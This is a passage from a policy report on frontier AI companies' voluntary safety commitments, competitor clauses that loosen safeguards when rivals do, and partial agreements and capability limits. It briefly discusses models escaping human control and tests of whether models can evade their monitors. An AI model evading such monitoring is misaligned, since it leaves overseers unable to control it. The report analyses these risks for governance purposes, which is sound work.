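| September 2023 | 8 | 45% | 37–53% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% | — |

Scores also varied greatly from one promise to another.

| What a company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reported its model's capabilities | 16 |
| It belonged to a forum for sharing safety practices | 16 |
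| Its forum shared information about risks | 7 |
| It shared non-public safety information with a government | 2 |
| Its safety tests covered every danger listed in the commitments | 2 |
| It helped citizens understand AI's capabilities and limits | 0 |

Companies have commercial reasons to advertise what their models can do, and they met the second indicator by joining a consortium run by a US government agency. Far fewer showed that they had taken steps that required them to be more open or to pay for wide-ranging tests. Cost doesn't fully explain this, since no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would be cheap.

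Companies scored lower on protecting model weights than on any other commitment. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, only because Palantir gets no points in the text and full marks in the detailed scores. Either way, at least ten companies had published nothing that earned a point.

### Whether the Seoul signers published policies and followed them

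The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised to publish a policy by a known date. By the end of 2025, the research group METR listed policies from 12 of the 20 signers, several of them published only days before the Paris summit. The eight without a listed policy were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute.

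A company can publish a policy that commits it to very little. Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the twelve policies in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Companies could therefore have avoided much of the weakness by copying one another, but they would still have fallen well short of what the researchers wanted.

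There is less evidence about whether companies followed their policies, because much of the relevant work is secret. Most of the known lapses concern publication. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied. xAI published a draft policy just before the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

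These cases are delays, which are less serious than releasing a model that a company's own policy should have stopped. No Seoul signer is publicly known to have cancelled a model because it crossed one of the company's thresholds. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this is because the models were safe enough, the thresholds were too high, or the companies added safeguards in time.

### Breadth and depth

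High compliance can be a poor measure of success. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states choose which treaties to sign, and that many treaties require little more than the signers would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states keep most of their treaties without any threat of punishment, and concluded that enforcement matters little.

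They called an agreement deep if it makes its parties act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Parties to a shallow agreement gain little by breaking it, so they comply without enforcement. Their compliance does not mean that they would also keep a deep agreement, which needs a stronger penalty because they would gain more by breaking it.

Depth can conflict with breadth, the number of parties that join. If everyone must accept the same terms and anyone can refuse, the terms can be no stricter than the least willing signer will accept. Suppose six developers each test a new model for two weeks before release, but would be willing to test for up to 12, 10, 10, 6, 4 and 2 weeks if a pledge required it.

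| Signers | Longest test that all of them accept | Extra weeks of testing, all signers together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 weeks | 24 |
| 4 | 6 weeks | 16 |
| 5 | 4 weeks | 10 |
| 6 | 2 weeks | 0 |

Every signer keeps its promise in all four cases, but the pledge with six signers changes nothing. The pledge with three signers adds the most testing, 24 extra weeks, but leaves three developers testing for only two weeks. If one careless release could harm everyone, those developers' short testing could matter more than the testing the pledge adds.

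The conflict is not inevitable. In a 1998 paper, Downs and colleagues argued that a group can maintain deeper cooperation if it starts with its keenest members and admits others gradually, which resembles what Weber found in experiments with growing groups. The political scientist Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that the trade-off arises when all members must adopt the same policy, but need not when each can accept a different one. The Seoul signers did roughly this by setting their own thresholds. Cautious and less cautious companies could therefore sign the same text, but a company could also choose a threshold it never expected to reach.

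The two pledges with the fewest signers are not the most demanding, so having more signers does not always make a pledge weaker. The six companies in the 2026 accord promised controls, audits and board reviews, while the much larger Seoul group promised not to build a model whose risks they could not control. The ten companies in the Paris Call promised to be able to shut their models down, but they did not agree on when they would have to. The White House commitments of 2023 did not become weaker when the group grew from seven to fifteen companies, and the change in the models they covered made them slightly stronger for companies behind the frontier.

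The EU code has the most signers and the strictest duties, but it is less of an exception than this suggests, because most of its 26 signers do not make models capable enough for the safety chapter to apply to them. Of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large training runs, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI signed that chapter. The strictest duties therefore apply to a small group, and Meta still refused to sign the code because of them. The signers would have had similar duties under the AI Act anyway, so they gave up less by signing than the code's text suggests.

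The trade-off is clearer in how companies treat individual promises. At Bletchley, only four developers made a demanding and specific promise, and six months later most of them had not kept it. Nearly all the White House signers kept the promises that suited their business, but very few showed that they had kept the harder ones. Zuckerberg described the accord as something the whole industry could accept, which also fits the theory, since a text with that aim has to be mild. Even so, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

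Six pledges from different years and governments are too few to test the theory properly, but they suggest that a small group is not enough to produce a deep agreement. The accord's signers may have wanted a short and undemanding text for reasons such as avoiding stricter laws or keeping good relations with the president, and involving fewer companies would not have changed that.

### Why later signers did worse

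Wang and colleagues scored all the companies once, over the same period, when early and late signers belonged to the same group of sixteen. The gap of 24 percentage points between the first two groups of White House signers therefore cannot show that commitments weaken as a group grows. A larger group might have made every company less careful, but that could not explain why some members did so much worse than others. Measuring the effect of growth would require comparing the same company's behaviour before and after others joined.

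Differences between the companies are a better explanation. The White House first approached developers at or near the frontier, then a more mixed group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. The first group also had two more months to publish documents, but this probably made little difference because the second group had over 15 months.

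Some commitments hardly applied to some companies. A firm that trains few models of its own has few weights to protect, so it could lose points unfairly. Companies that made no sound or images got undeserved credit for labelling them. Without the seven indicators on weight security and labelling, the first group averages 68 per cent and the second 40 per cent. The gap grows from 24 to 28 percentage points, so these two problems do not explain it. Cohere, IBM and NVIDIA, which signed later but train their own language models, averaged 49 per cent on the full set of indicators.

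Inflection signed with the first group but scored only 37 per cent, the same as Adobe and Stability AI in the second. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff nine months before the study period ended, and signing early did not help Inflection's score once it had stopped competing at the frontier. Without Inflection, the first group's average rises to 74 per cent.

Company size does not explain the scores well. Apple and NVIDIA, which are among the largest companies in the world by value, scored 13 and 50 per cent. Anthropic was far smaller and scored 80 per cent.

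The number of safety staff may matter more, but the study doesn't include it. One indicator was whether a company gave its trust and safety teams real resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, although OpenAI had the highest total score. Companies with large policy and safety departments may also publish more about their work, which would raise their scores even if they were no more careful.

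The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The researchers gave one of the 30 points for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, so membership directly explains only a small part of the gap. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, or it may have attracted companies that were already keeping them. The second explanation probably accounts for more of the gap, because Amazon and Meta joined only seven months before the scoring period ended.

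Ten of the Seoul pledge's 16 original signers (63 per cent) were on METR's list of published policies by the end of 2025, as were two of the four that joined later (50 per cent). One more policy from a late signer would have reversed the order. The gap was clearer by home country, with nine of the eleven American signers on the list but only three of the nine from elsewhere. American companies may have faced more attention from researchers and journalists, and more of them were close to the frontier.

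### Vague wording and changes of government

A company can also fall short because its promise is vague. The 2023 signers promised to "protect children", for example, without saying from what or how. Meta got the point for this commitment by working with two child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse harder to detect. Meta also thought that publishing details about its models met the commitment to share information, but Wang and colleagues counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. They recommend that future commitments specify the goal, what evidence would show success and which kinds of company each promise applies to.

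The parties that receive information or check compliance can also change. In the study by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic got their points for sharing information with a government because they had agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration later reorganized that body and renamed it; it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A company might be less willing to share damaging test results if it thought politicians would see them first, or might expect more lenient treatment if it was on good terms with them.

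Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody withdrew the White House commitments that companies had also made in 2023. The companies had said they would follow these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, but a company that quietly stopped doing so would face no penalty.

### From promises to law

Some of the promises have since become binding. In September 2025, California adopted a law that requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety policy of the kind the Seoul signers had promised, follow it, and report serious incidents. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies whether or not a developer signed in Seoul. The EU code turned the same idea into detailed duties, which a regulator oversees under the AI Act.

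Turning voluntary pledges into law is useful as the field grows because a new developer cannot avoid a law by declining to sign. It also protects companies that keep their promises from losing ground to those that don't. But a law based on companies' own policies has the same weaknesses as those policies. If a developer sets its thresholds so high that no model reaches them, requiring it to follow its policy will not slow it down.

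The 2026 accord leaves room for a similar development, stating that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into laws and regulations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House AI task force, may instead allow the companies to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

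By December 2026, Congress was discussing three bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

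## Company policies that loosen safeguards when a rival does

Several leading developers have safety policies that let them weaken a safeguard if a rival lacks a comparable one. Such a competitor clause can give a firm a reason to do less when another is careless, so it is one way that having more developers could make companies less cautious. Companies sign industry-wide pledges together, but each writes its own competitor clause and decides when it applies.

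### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Companies justify these clauses by appealing to marginal risk, the danger a model adds compared with some baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider the general idea sensible. A company might compare its model with a world without AI models, with the models available in 2023, or with its own previous model. A careless rival cannot change any of these baselines, but a competitor clause uses the rival's current model as the baseline, so the standard falls when the rival takes fewer precautions.

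Suppose criminals would succeed in an attack 2 per cent of the time without AI and 5 per cent of the time with a capable, unprotected model. Releasing such a model adds 3 percentage points of risk compared with a world without AI. If a rival has already released an equally capable unprotected model, a second release seems to add no risk, although the criminals still succeed 5 per cent of the time.

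Other industries rarely reason this way. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, which stops standards from slipping. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker precautions because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### What each policy allows

OpenAI has the most explicit clause, in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. The framework requires safeguards once a model reaches a High or Critical level of ability in an area such as cybersecurity. If another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall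 risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, according to AiNews. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it would revise the framework, but in September it was still using the framework to classify models.

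Anthropic had a similar clause until February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out certain protections the company plans whatever its rivals do and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to stricter standards in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it must have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, Anthropic must at least match their precautions. In both cases it would delay its own models if necessary.

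Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is not clearly ahead and even one close competitor is careless, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing anyway. This is more likely to happen with ten close competitors than with two, because all of them would have to be careful to prevent it.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its risk reports. When a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints directors, must also approve the report. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on such a comparison, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation.

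Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, makes rivals' safeguards a factor in ordinary decisions instead of covering them in a separate clause. When reviewers decide whether to release a model that could help with a cyberattack or a weapon, they may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Google may also accept weaker protection against theft than it recommends if that protection matches what other companies apply to similar models.

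An "appropriate governance function" at Google must approve the remaining risk before a model is released. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI team member, objects that this leaves unclear who can block a release. Google aims to inform governments if a model that has reached a critical capability level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This applies only if the remaining risk is large enough, whereas OpenAI must announce any use of its clause on loosening safeguards when a rival does.

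Meta built the comparison with rivals into its danger threshold. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model is at the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means two equally dangerous models could each keep the other below the threshold. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test. The definition does not specify who decides, or require Meta to announce when a rival's model changes the result.

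xAI had a published policy by October 2025, but Williams and colleagues did not list it among the companies that measure risk against competitors. They also listed no such provision for NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver, G42 or Shanghai AI Lab, though they described their count of six companies as a minimum. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The last two compare their models with other available tools, which could include rivals' models.

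A company whose policy has no clause letting it loosen safeguards when a rival does can still rewrite the policy, so it is not necessarily more cautious. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the thirteen organizations that had published a safety policy, so they had no public commitment of this kind to relax.

| Date | Policy | Provision about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI, first version | None |
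| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | May loosen limits only in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments |
| May 2024 | Google, version 1.0 | None |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | May lower safeguards if another developer passes, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google, version 2.0 | Adopting the protocols may depend on whether others do |
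| February 2025 | Meta, first version | Counts only dangers that its own model uniquely enables |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Adds its competitor clause |
| September 2025 | Google, version 3.0 | Drops the February sentence but keeps comparisons with rivals' security |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Separates its own plans from stricter industry-wide recommendations |

These provisions spread while the number of developers above the compute threshold grew from three to twelve. Companies may have adopted them because of the added competition, but models were also approaching the companies' danger thresholds, which made the promised safeguards more likely to burden the companies.

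### The chance that some rival relaxes

Suppose each of *n* rivals independently has a 10 per cent chance of lowering a safeguard in a given year. The chance that none does is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 19 per cent for two rivals, 41 per cent for five and 65 per cent for ten. For ten rivals to have the same 19 per cent chance as two, each one's chance of lowering a safeguard would have to be about 2 per cent.

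Real developers do not decide independently. They face many of the same laws, customers and investors, so conditions that tempt one to relax its safeguards will probably tempt others. In the third column below, each rival has an 18 per cent chance of relaxing in half of all years and a 2 per cent chance in the other half. The average is still 10 per cent, but relaxations cluster in the 18 per cent years, so there are more years in which no rival relaxes.

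| Number of rivals | Independent decisions | Partly shared conditions | All relax together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 52% | 10% |

*Chance that at least one rival lowers the safeguard in a year.*

If developers relax their safeguards when a rival does, the number that relax can rise greatly. If each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance of relaxing its safeguards in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so that year is one in ten billion. If each would follow the first to relax, the chance is 65 per cent.

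A competitor clause could deter a breach in the same way as a cartel's threat of retaliation, because a company might not loosen its safeguards first if it expects rivals to follow. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than a careless rival weakens this threat, since that rival would keep some of its advantage.

Most developers are also too far behind to trigger a clause. OpenAI's applies only to a rival at the High or Critical level, so the number that matters for the newest dangers is closer to the four developers known to be within 100 days of the best model than to the fifteen or more that train their own models. Other developers may reach the same level later, though, and if one of them publishes its model's weights, anyone can try to train the safeguards away. That developer alone could then trigger the clause almost automatically, and the number of other rivals would hardly matter.

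### Whether holding out alone lowers the risk

Defenders of competitor clauses think that a firm that holds back alone can fall behind without making AI safer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Google says some protections are much less valuable to society unless the whole field adopts them. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

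Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Part of the disagreement depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a criminal refused by one developer's model has an 80 per cent chance of being able to use any given unprotected rival instead. If there is one such rival, a firm that removes its own safeguards helps the 20 per cent of criminals who couldn't use that rival, but if there are five, it helps very few, because almost every criminal could get help elsewhere.

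Each additional model with loose safeguards adds to the risk of losing control. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, and a second such model could double the risk. If each model's risk is independent, loosening safeguards on one more adds almost a full percentage point, however many rivals have already loosened theirs.

| Unprotected rivals already | Criminals helped only by the next firm to relax | Loss-of-control risk that firm adds |
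|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.99 points |
| 2 | 4% | 0.98 points |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.95 points |

More careless rivals therefore strengthen the case for relaxing safeguards against misuse, but do little to justify relaxing safeguards against loss of control. Even for misuse, the example may overstate the case. Criminals may not know which model is the most dangerous, may find an open-weight model hard to run, or may achieve more with two models than with one. Accidents such as harmful medical advice also become more common as more people use poorly protected models.

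A company can also misjudge its rivals. Before relaxing its safeguards, it must establish that a rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not add much risk. Williams and colleagues point out that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. A company knows less about a competitor's model than about its own, and commercial pressure gives it a reason to believe that relaxing its safeguards is justified.

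Small increases in risk can add up even if every company judges its own correctly. If ten companies each consider a 5 per cent increase in total risk too small to matter, and each makes one such change in turn, the total rises by 63 per cent. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which one defector leads many others to relax their safeguards quickly. OpenAI's promise to stay above the careless firm limits how far its safeguards can fall, but they could still fall very low, because the least careful developer would largely set the standard, as with any weakest-link good.

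Courts might not accept as a defence that a rival would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. No single mine's precautions would have saved the worker, yet some courts would hold every mine liable. A developer that adopts a safeguard and later removes it would also struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The EU's code of practice appears to let companies compare their protection against theft with that of open models, but it is less clear whether it allows similar comparisons for other safeguards.

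### Whether any company has used a clause

No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have to announce doing so, and its main safety announcements of August and September 2026 describe stronger safeguards. Anthropic's published record of policy changes mentions no use of its old clause. Google and Meta could make comparisons with rivals in internal reviews, so the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence that they haven't invoked one.

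OpenAI and Anthropic may already have met their policies' conditions for loosening safeguards, since Google's and xAI's models did much worse than theirs in FAR.AI's tests. Neither company is known to have loosened its safeguards in response.

The closest example is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic dropped that commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement reported by Firstpost. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. In LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed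 about whether earlier commitments of this kind had ever meant pausing alone.

Anthropic gave up a promise about future models and blamed the intensity of competition. This is direct evidence that competition weakened a commitment, although it comes from a company with an interest in blaming its rivals and the government. Anthropic said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The intense competition it described could come from one close rival as easily as from ten distant ones.

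OpenAI, by contrast, slowed some of its training that summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It acted after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its new monitoring system used about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored.

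OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI did not make these measures conditional on its rivals doing the same. Despite a two-week delay, the model still tied for first place on Epoch's index in October. But the delay was much shorter than the three months by which the best open-weight model trailed in December, and a pause long enough for rivals to catch up would have been a harder test of OpenAI's willingness to act alone.

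## Agreements among the leading companies only

A developer that cannot hold back alone might be able to do so together with its two or three closest rivals, even if other developers carry on. This would be a partial agreement, meaning one that binds only some rivals. A capable developer that has not joined is an outsider. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published ideas for limiting how far their models advance. If a partial agreement can work, the total number of developers matters less than the number that must hold back for it to succeed.

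### The smallest group that gains

The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), analysed dilemmas in which many people each do better by defecting, whatever the others do. He used *k* for the smallest number of them who could cooperate while the rest defect and still be better off than if everyone defected.

The safety-test dilemma from the first section shows how to find it. A firm that cuts the test gains 3 and lowers every firm's payoff by 2. If all *n* firms cut the test, each gets 3 − 2*n*. If *k* firms keep it and the rest cut it, each of the *k* gets −2(*n* − *k*). Those firms are better off than if everyone had cut the test when

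−2(*n* − *k*) > 3 − 2*n*, or 2*k* > 3

Two firms are therefore enough for an agreement to benefit its members, however many other firms there are. Each member gives up 3 but saves 2 through its own restraint and another 2 through its partner's. With ten firms in total, the two members get −16 each instead of −17, while the eight outsiders get −13 each.

The minimum stays at two because each firm bears the full harm however many others there are. If cutting a test instead causes total damage of 8, split equally among all *n* firms, the *k* firms that keep the test save 8*k*/*n* each, so *k* must be more than 3*n*/8. This requires at least two firms out of five, four out of ten, or eight out of twenty.

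### Who would stay and who would join

An agreement can make its members better off than they would be without one and still collapse, because each member might do better outside it. The economist Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors gave the standard test in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983). A cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, after accounting for how the move would change the cartel's price. In their model, the cartel sets the price and outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. They proved that such a market always has a stable cartel if the number of firms is finite.

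Among the ten firms, only a club of two is stable if members keep the safety test only while doing so leaves them better off than if no firm did. If one of the two left, the other would get −18 by carrying on alone, so it would give up too and both would get −17. Each therefore prefers to stay and get −16. In a club of three, each member would get −14, but any one of them could leave and get −13, because the other two would continue. An outsider therefore has no reason to join a club of two, and larger clubs shrink to two in the same way.

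Scott Barrett applied this reasoning to treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Nobody can force a state to sign a treaty, so its terms must make members want to stay. Barrett found that such treaties tend to have few members when cooperation would bring large gains, and can attract many only when cooperation would add little to what states would do anyway. The result was much the same when states dealt with each other repeatedly, because members would renegotiate rather than carry out a punishment that also hurt them.

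The safety-test example produces the same pattern if the cost of keeping the test varies while the harm from cutting it stays at 2 for each of the ten firms.

| What a firm gives up by keeping the test | Members in the stable club | Total gain from the club | Total gain if all ten kept the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 34 | 170 |
| 7 | 4 | 52 | 130 |
| 11 | 6 | 54 | 90 |
| 15 | 8 | 40 | 50 |
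| 19 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When the test costs 3, the stable club achieves a fifth of what the ten firms could gain together. All ten join when it costs 19, but they then gain very little by cooperating.

Such a club survives as the number of developers grows, but it becomes less useful. With a cost of 3, the club has two members however many firms there are, so it delivers 40 per cent of the possible gain among five firms, 20 per cent among ten and 10 per cent among twenty.

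These figures treat all firms as equally dangerous, which probably makes a club of leading AI developers look worse than it is. If most of the danger comes from the three most capable developers, restraint by those three could remove most of it. But the example leaves out customers, who may move to an outsider with fewer scruples. If each member of a partial club lost another 2 because customers left, it would lose 5 in total by keeping the test, and the smallest club that gained would have three members instead of two.

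### The planned standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organization that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies. They are modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Hassabis expected industry to supply most of the money, because the body would need to hire scarce specialists and pay for large-scale tests.

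The companies first wanted federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information reported that by late September the companies intended to go ahead without the government and launch the organization by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and were considering several well-known people as its chief executive. The government might still become involved, since the White House's AI task force may allow companies to set up a self-regulatory organization.

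The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. This is the middle grade of cooperation. The companies have not said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

A broker that deals with the American public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine its members or bar them from the business and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. A voluntary authority for AI developers would lack this legal backing. Developers could leave if they disliked a standard, or ignore it if they had never joined. The authority would have to pass the same stability test as a cartel or a treaty, and the theory suggests that it could keep its members only by requiring little of them or by staying small.

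The authority could still influence developers that don't join. If large customers or insurers began to require a certificate from an approved auditor, a company outside the authority would lose sales without one, and so would a member that left. This pressure would be strongest on firms that sell to cautious businesses and weakest on developers that give their model weights away.

### Limits on capability

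OpenAI's proposals in November went further than common tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits on AI development, measured by a common metric called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

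Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the next fragment of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning.

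On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Where to set the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

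Altman and Brockman think every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Until someone settles these questions, a developer can endorse the proposal without agreeing to give up anything specific.

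Companies would also have to revisit the limits often. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would take under four months to get from one limit to another set 0.05 lower, which would have taken more than two years at the old rate. More of the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied ended because of disputes over terms than because of cheating, so frequent bargaining over the next limit could itself endanger an agreement.

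### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which account for much of recent models' capability, and because companies could game it.

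*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |

A rule forbidding any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A low loss therefore indicates that a model is at least fairly capable, but training after the first stage may have made a model with a high loss even more capable.

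Kaplan expects that a limit on loss would also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict and which may be harder to make safe. Cartels have had the same problem when members agreed on a price and then competed on credit terms or delivery.

Kaplan proposed three measures instead of a single number: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside each company would verify the results, including those for models that nobody outside the company can use.

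Dario Amodei has suggested that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. This would slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next, while still letting companies sell the models they have. Companies would have to agree on which models the delay covers and when training ends, but not on how capable a model is.

| Proposal | What it would bind companies to | Who is outside | How anyone would check |
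|---|---|---|---|
| Standards authority | Common rules on tests and incident reports | Every developer except Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as planned in September | Auditors the authority certifies; penalties undecided |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Adequate safeguards before passing each limit | Nobody by design, but each company must choose to accept the limits | Perplexity as a possible measure; no checker named |
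| Kaplan's alternative | Limits based on three measures | The same as for OpenAI's proposal | Independent auditors inside each company |
| Amodei's delay | A waiting period before new models help with AI research | Any developer that does not adopt it | Records of how models and chips are used |

### What an auditor could verify

One obstacle to checking compliance is that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish losses measured on their own data and in their own units. OpenAI, for example, uses text from its own codebase. Outsiders can compare how quickly the two companies' losses fall, but a loss of 0.9 at one company is not equivalent to 0.9 at the other. A common limit would require a shared set of test text that nobody had used in training.

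An auditor also cannot rely on spotting enormous training runs. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less. Some of these were among the most capable models of the year.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more detailed scheme, in which each company logs every job it runs on its chips, including the chip time, purpose, model and data involved. Companies would then publish the share of their computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In an illustrative example, this share is 66 per cent without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it is 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen accept that companies could defeat the basic version by disguising their work. With stronger auditing,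 they think the error would be about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

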